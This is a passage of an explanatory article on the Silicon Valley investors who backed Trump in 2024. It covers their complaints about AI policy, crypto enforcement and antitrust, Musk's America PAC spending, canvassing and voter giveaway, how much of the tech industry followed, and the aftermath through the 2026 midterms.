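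As Masnick argues in Techdirt, this is more heavy-handed than Biden's policy. Biden asked for reports based on published thresholds, while Trump's officials have held back a finished model and negotiated privately with a few large companies. One of those officials, former a16z partner Sriram Krishnan, helped arrange early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. In Andreessen and Horowitz's defense, the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024, and a Democratic administration might have responded with stricter rules.

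### Crypto

Andreessen and Horowitz accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of trying to crush crypto through lawsuits. Critics call this "regulation by enforcement", meaning an agency sets policy through lawsuits and settlements instead of published rules. Horowitz said the agency had sued, "I think, over 30 of our companies", according to DL News.

The most important of these cases was against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange and an a16z investment. In June 2023 the SEC accused it of running an unregistered securities exchange. Coinbase replied that the agency had let it go public in 2021 and was now suing it after refusing to write rules for crypto companies to follow.

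Court rulings supported the complaint about the SEC's methods more than the complaint that it was acting illegally. In March 2024 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, which makes it hard to say, as Andreessen did, that the SEC was "going outside the law". In January 2025, however, an appeals court found that the agency had not properly explained its refusal to write rules.

The two men also objected to Biden's veto of a measure that would have overturned SEC guidance on crypto. The guidance, issued by the agency's staff in 2022, told companies holding crypto for customers to record it as a liability on their own balance sheets, which made the business expensive for banks. Congress passed the measure in May 2024 with support from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The complaint was fair, since part of Biden's own party thought the guidance went too far.

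The best argument for the regulators was FTX, a crypto exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misused customers' money. Fortune notes that neither man mentioned it on the podcast. Coinbase was not accused of anything similar, and fraud at one exchange does not prove that another broke the law by failing to register. But registered exchanges have to meet standards for disclosure and handling customers' assets, and FTX showed what can happen without them. The SEC issued the custody guidance several months before the collapse, so FTX can explain only why Biden kept it.

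Andreessen and Horowitz were hardly neutral, since their firm, a16z, had a great deal of money in crypto. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024), the political scientist Dave Karpf argues that the firm's politics simply follow its portfolio. Its financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but does not make them false.

The Republican platform promised to end the "unlawful and unAmerican Crypto crackdown", protect Bitcoin mining and oppose a digital currency issued by the central bank. Masnick suggests in Techdirt that Trump rewrote part of the platform after his dinner with the two investors. This is possible, since the dinner came a few days before the platform. But Andreessen said the explicit mention of crypto surprised him, which would be odd if he had asked for it.

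Trump's SEC withdrew the custody guidance in January 2025 and dropped the Coinbase case in February. That month it also closed investigations of OpenSea and Uniswap, two more a16z companies. In July 2025 Trump signed a law setting federal rules for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Of the four complaints, crypto is the one where the two men most clearly got what they wanted. But dropping cases, like bringing them, sets policy without written rules, so it did not by itself resolve their objection to the SEC's methods.

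### Antitrust

The Little Tech Agenda complains about blocked sales of startups but does not name any deals. The best-known example from the period is Adobe's planned $20 billion purchase of the design company Figma, which the two companies abandoned in December 2023. They blamed British and European regulators, whom Biden did not control.

The economic argument behind the complaint is serious. Many successful startups are sold to larger companies rather than listed on the stock market. If regulators scare off the buyers, investors earn less from their successes and may fund fewer new companies.

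The case for merger control starts from the same fact. A dominant company can buy a young rival before it becomes a threat, which rewards the startup's investors but protects the buyer from competition. Other startups then face a stronger incumbent. A startup that refuses to sell can grow into a large company itself. According to The Free Press, Andreessen was the only one telling Mark Zuckerberg to turn down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook in 2006. The company was worth $1.4 trillion by late 2024.

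Facebook later bought two a16z investments, Instagram and Oculus. Karpf argues that this is why the firm opposes big tech companies only when they compete with its startups and is happy for them to buy those startups. The Little Tech Agenda warns that incumbents want to "strangle startup competition in the cradle" but also complains when the government stops incumbents from buying startups, and it doesn't reconcile the two positions.

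Karpf goes further, saying the main reason so much of Silicon Valley backed Trump was Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers along with the Justice Department. That is probably wrong about Andreessen and Horowitz, who devoted far more of their case to taxes, AI and crypto. His explanation also fits badly with Trump's choice of running mate, Vance, who in February 2024 had praised Khan as one of the few people in Biden's administration doing a good job. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed the ticket the day after Trump picked Vance.

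Trump replaced Khan, but his FTC kept much of her approach to mergers. In February 2025 its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency would keep using the 2023 merger guidelines, which it and the Justice Department had adopted under Biden, though the agency has been more willing to settle with merging companies than it was under Khan. The FTC also took Meta to trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, in a case it had first filed in December 2020, during Trump's first term. The FTC lost in November 2025, when a judge found that Meta did not hold a monopoly.

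## The money, how much of the industry followed, and how the alliance fared

Musk supplied most of the money that the four men put behind Trump. He spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $2.5 million by October, and Sacks's fundraiser in June reportedly brought in $12 million from his guests.

### America PAC

Musk supported Trump mainly through America PAC, a super PAC founded in May 2024. He took credit for it in a July interview with the psychologist Jordan Peterson, but it had raised about $8.8 million by June 30, before he gave anything, according to FactCheck.org's *America PAC* (2024). Early donors included Lonsdale, the Sequoia partners Doug Leone and Shaun Maguire, and the crypto investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss. Lonsdale reportedly helped lead the group, and two Republican operatives who had worked for DeSantis reportedly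 helped run it.

In mid-July The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk planned to give America PAC $45 million a month. Musk replied with a meme that read "Fake Gnus" (Roytburg, 2024, *Elon Musk denies donating $45 million monthly to Trump-supporting PAC*). A week later he told Peterson that the report was "not true" and that he would give at "a much lower level".

In July Musk denied a report that he planned to give $45 million a month, and at first he gave less. The Hill's *Elon Musk loaded $75 million into his pro-Trump super PAC* lists seven gifts from July through September, an average of $25 million a month. By mid-October his total had passed $118.5 million, so he had given at least $43 million in about two weeks. Wright and Leeds-Matthews, in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, put his final total for America PAC at about a quarter of a billion dollars,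 based on year-end filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). That is more than the $180 million he would have given over four months at the reported rate.

Before 2024 he had been a minor donor. According to Roytburg, he gave an average of about $80,000 per election cycle from 2004 to 2020, split almost evenly between the parties.

Musk also gave $20.5 million to RBG PAC, which was named after the late liberal justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and tried to make Trump's position on abortion look more moderate. The PAC registered on October 16 and did not have to name its donors before the election, so voters could not know who funded it. The Hill's *Musk spent at least $250M to help elect Trump, filings show* later reported that Musk was its only funder.

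### Paying people to knock on doors

America PAC spent $261 million, more than $97 million of it on canvassing. Presidential campaigns usually organize much of their canvassing themselves or through their party, but Trump's campaign handed a large part of it to outside groups. An FEC ruling that March had allowed this.

Super PACs normally have to act independently of the candidate, because federal law treats spending that a group coordinates with a campaign as a gift to the campaign. A Texas political group asked the FEC whether this applied to paid canvassing. The commission's answer, summarized in the FEC's *AO 2024-01* (2024), was that it did not, for two reasons:

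- Canvassers' scripts and leaflets are not "public communications", a category that covers broadcasts, mass mailings and phone banks. The rule on coordinated communications therefore does not apply to them.
- They are still communications of some kind, and the commission's general rule on coordinated spending leaves out the cost of producing and distributing communications.

So neither rule covered canvassing. Under the one restriction the commission kept, a group makes a contribution if it passes on its canvassing data for less than the market price.

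Trump's political director, James Blair, reportedly called the ruling a "game-changer". *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the remark. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group, filed the complaint in May 2026 to overturn the ruling. It argues that Congress made all coordinated spending a contribution, and that the FEC cannot exempt one kind through definitions in its own rules. The argument is serious, since a federal appeals court in 2024 rejected similar reasoning by the FEC about internet spending. The center also complains that the public cannot tell what the groups and the campaign did together. America PAC reported its canvassing as independent spending and did not say whether it had coordinated any of it with Trump's campaign.

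The arrangement mattered more because Trump was short of money. NPR's *Elon Musk has given $75 million, so far* (2024) reports that Trump's main joint fundraising committee raised $145 million over the summer, while Harris's raised $633 million.

The canvassing went badly for much of the fall. In September, dozens of Republican officials and activists in swing states told the Associated Press that they had rarely or never seen America PAC's canvassers, according to ABC News' *GOP in swing states say they see scant signs of groups door-knocking*. The PAC had just replaced its canvassing company in Arizona and Nevada. A month later, Reuters reported that it was missing its targets in some states and investigating claims that canvassers had lied about how many voters they reached, in a story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Ground Game Sputters* (2024). Washington Monthly (2024) cites leaked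 data, obtained by The Guardian, in which about a quarter of reported door knocks were flagged as possibly fake. The flags don't prove fraud, though paid canvassers have an obvious reason to invent visits.

### The $1 million giveaway

America PAC also paid voters directly. In October it offered people in seven swing states $47, and later $100, for signing a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms, or for getting others to sign. The petition had no legal effect and was probably meant to find potential Trump voters and collect their contact details.

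On October 19 Musk announced that the PAC would also give $1 million a day until Election Day to a signer chosen "randomly". Only registered voters in the swing states could enter. Federal law forbids paying people to register, and the campaign finance lawyer Brendan Fischer told the Associated Press that requiring entrants to be registered came close to the legal limit (Fortune, 2024).

Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, a Democrat, sued to stop the giveaway as an illegal lottery. At a hearing the day before the election, Musk's lawyer Chris Gober argued that the winners "are not chosen by chance", Michigan Public (2024) reported. He said the PAC vetted them in advance and hired them as spokespeople. Judge Angelo Foglietta let the giveaway continue. In his written opinion a week later, he found that Krasner had offered no evidence of misuse "beyond mere speculation", according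 to CBS News.

Gober's defense defeated the lottery charge but gave entrants a reason to sue. Two proposed class actions accuse Musk of tricking voters into handing over personal information for a prize they had no real chance of winning. In June 2026 a magistrate judge in Texas ordered him to testify under oath and recommended that a fraud claim in one of the cases go ahead. Reuters reported that America PAC's director, Christopher Young, had testified that he was "surprised" by Musk's choice of words because he and the lawyers had planned the program differently. In a separate suit, three swing-state voters say the PAC never paid them what it owed for signatures and referrals (Fortune (2025)).

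Wright and Leeds-Matthews put the cost of the giveaways at more than $50 million. The 18 winners account for only $18 million, so most of the rest probably went to the smaller payments.

### Whether the money won votes

Trump's wins in all seven swing states are weak evidence of America PAC's effect, because much of his gain in 2024 clearly had other causes. Santa Clara County swung 8 points toward him, as did California as a whole, though neither campaign seriously contested the state.

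The best evidence in America PAC's favor is a case study of the campaign by Grassroots Targeting, a voter-targeting firm that is an interested party. It found that in the battleground states Trump turned out a higher share of his target voters than Harris did of hers, and that the gap was wider among people who vote less regularly, the group the PAC concentrated on. However, each campaign chooses its own targets, and if it picks likely supporters well, many of them will vote whether or not anyone knocks on their doors. To measure the effect of canvassing, the PAC would have had to compare the voters it canvassed with similar voters it left alone.

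Field experiments give reason to doubt that America PAC changed many minds. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, drew on 49 of them and found that contact from campaigns persuades very few voters in general elections. But those experiments took place before 2024, and America PAC was mainly trying to get existing supporters to vote, which is easier than converting opponents.

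The case that the giveaway helped Trump is weaker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the first three winners were registered Republicans who had already voted. Political scientists told ABC News that Musk was probably reaching people who already planned to vote for Trump, though they thought the publicity might bring out some young men. America PAC probably added some Trump votes, but nobody appears to have shown that it decided a state.

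### How much of the industry followed

Other prominent people in tech gave to Harris. Most of the figures for the largest gifts known by mid-October 2024 come from NPR, but the figure for Hastings's gift comes from *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (Mathews, 2024).

| Donor | Background | Supported | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Mellon | Railroad heir | Trump | $125 million |
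| Miriam Adelson | Casinos | Trump | $100 million |
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | Trump | $75 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | Financial data and media | Harris | $19 million |
| Reid Hoffman | LinkedIn | Harris | $10 million |
| Reed Hastings | Netflix | Harris | $7 million |
| Marc Andreessen | a16z | Trump | $2.5 million |
| Ben Horowitz | a16z | Trump | $2.5 million |

Without Musk, tech's money for Trump looks modest. Hastings alone had promised more than Andreessen and Horowitz had given together. The two men's endorsement drew attention because of who they were and because it came through their firm.

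Horowitz also hedged in October, when he said he would make a "significant donation" to support Harris. He had endorsed Trump when Biden was still the opponent, so a new Democratic candidate could reasonably have changed his view. But the planned donation makes it doubtful that he had joined the political right for good.

Investors were openly divided by late July. Hastings, the former Meta executive Sheryl Sandberg and the investor Ron Conway had publicly backed Harris, and a group called VCs for Kamala had formed. Sequoia declined to take a side as a firm, though Leone and Maguire backed Trump and another of its investors, Michael Moritz, was a longtime Democratic donor. Several founders told Mathews that a16z had crossed a line by endorsing a candidate as a firm. Others were unconcerned. Anu Duggal, who runs a fund for female founders, hosted more than 100 of them the day after the endorsement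 and said the subject hardly came up.

Silicon Valley's voters moved toward Trump much less than its best-known investors did. Santa Clara County voted 68 to 28 percent for Harris, according to *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025), an Associated Press report. Biden had won more than 72 percent there. The swing matched the rest of California's, so it is no sign of a shift particular to tech. The county's vote is only a rough guide to the industry, since most of its voters do not work in tech and many tech workers live elsewhere. But the county's Republican Party also told Riccardi that few of its new members came from the industry. Lenny Siegel, a liberal former mayor of Mountain View, described the shift as "a handful of people who've gotten the attention".

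More executives made public gestures of support after Trump won. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave $1 million to the inauguration and attended it, as did Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their reasons may have been quite different from those of the four who endorsed Trump in the summer. During the campaign, Trump had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg, and the head of any large company has reason to stay on good terms with a president. Counting everyone at the inauguration as part of the tech right would greatly overstate the movement's size.

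### Sacks, Musk and Andreessen in Trump's second term

Sacks has had the most lasting influence on policy. He was the White House adviser on AI and crypto for the first year of Trump's second term, then became an outside adviser. Basu reported in September 2026 that he still had direct access to the president and co-chaired Trump's science council. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained in 2024 that large companies wrote the rules for startups. Andreessen now sits on the council with Zuckerberg, who heads one of the largest companies, and David Friedberg, Sacks's podcast co-host.

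Musk rose faster and fell out with Trump sooner. He became a senior adviser and helped set up DOGE. In mid-2025 he quarreled publicly with Trump over the president's tax and spending bill, and in July he proposed an "America Party". By August he appeared to be dropping the idea, according to The Independent. Democrats still linked him to Trump after the break, and were still attacking him by name in their victory speeches in November 2026.

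### The 2026 midterms

Those speeches followed a heavy Republican defeat. The morning after the vote, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reported that Democrats had flipped at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would win at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said AI chief executives should testify under oath (AFP, *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*, 2026).

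How much of this was about tech is open to dispute. Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, calls the result a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview, while Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, describes industry insiders who reject that interpretation. Data centers and AI were an issue in some races. But presidents' parties usually lose seats in midterms, and critics, including Calacanis on *All-In*, were also attacking Trump over inflation and Iran. Tech companies and executives had also given to both parties, as In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* points out, so a Democratic victory was not a defeat for every tech donor.

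The political damage to the industry is clearer. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026) summarizes an article arguing that tech leaders were wrong to tie themselves to one president when their projects would outlast him. The article is mostly about Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman, neither of whom was among the endorsers of summer 2024. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some tech leaders were already planning a change of strategy.

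Some of Trump's conservative allies pressed him to break with the tech industry. *The right's battle to pull Trump away from Big Tech* (Curi, 2026) reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Oren Cass, founder of the think tank American Compass, were using a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia to make the case. Reports had linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an alleged Chinese spy. Bannon wanted to cut off all chip sales to China, but Trump called Huang a "Legend."
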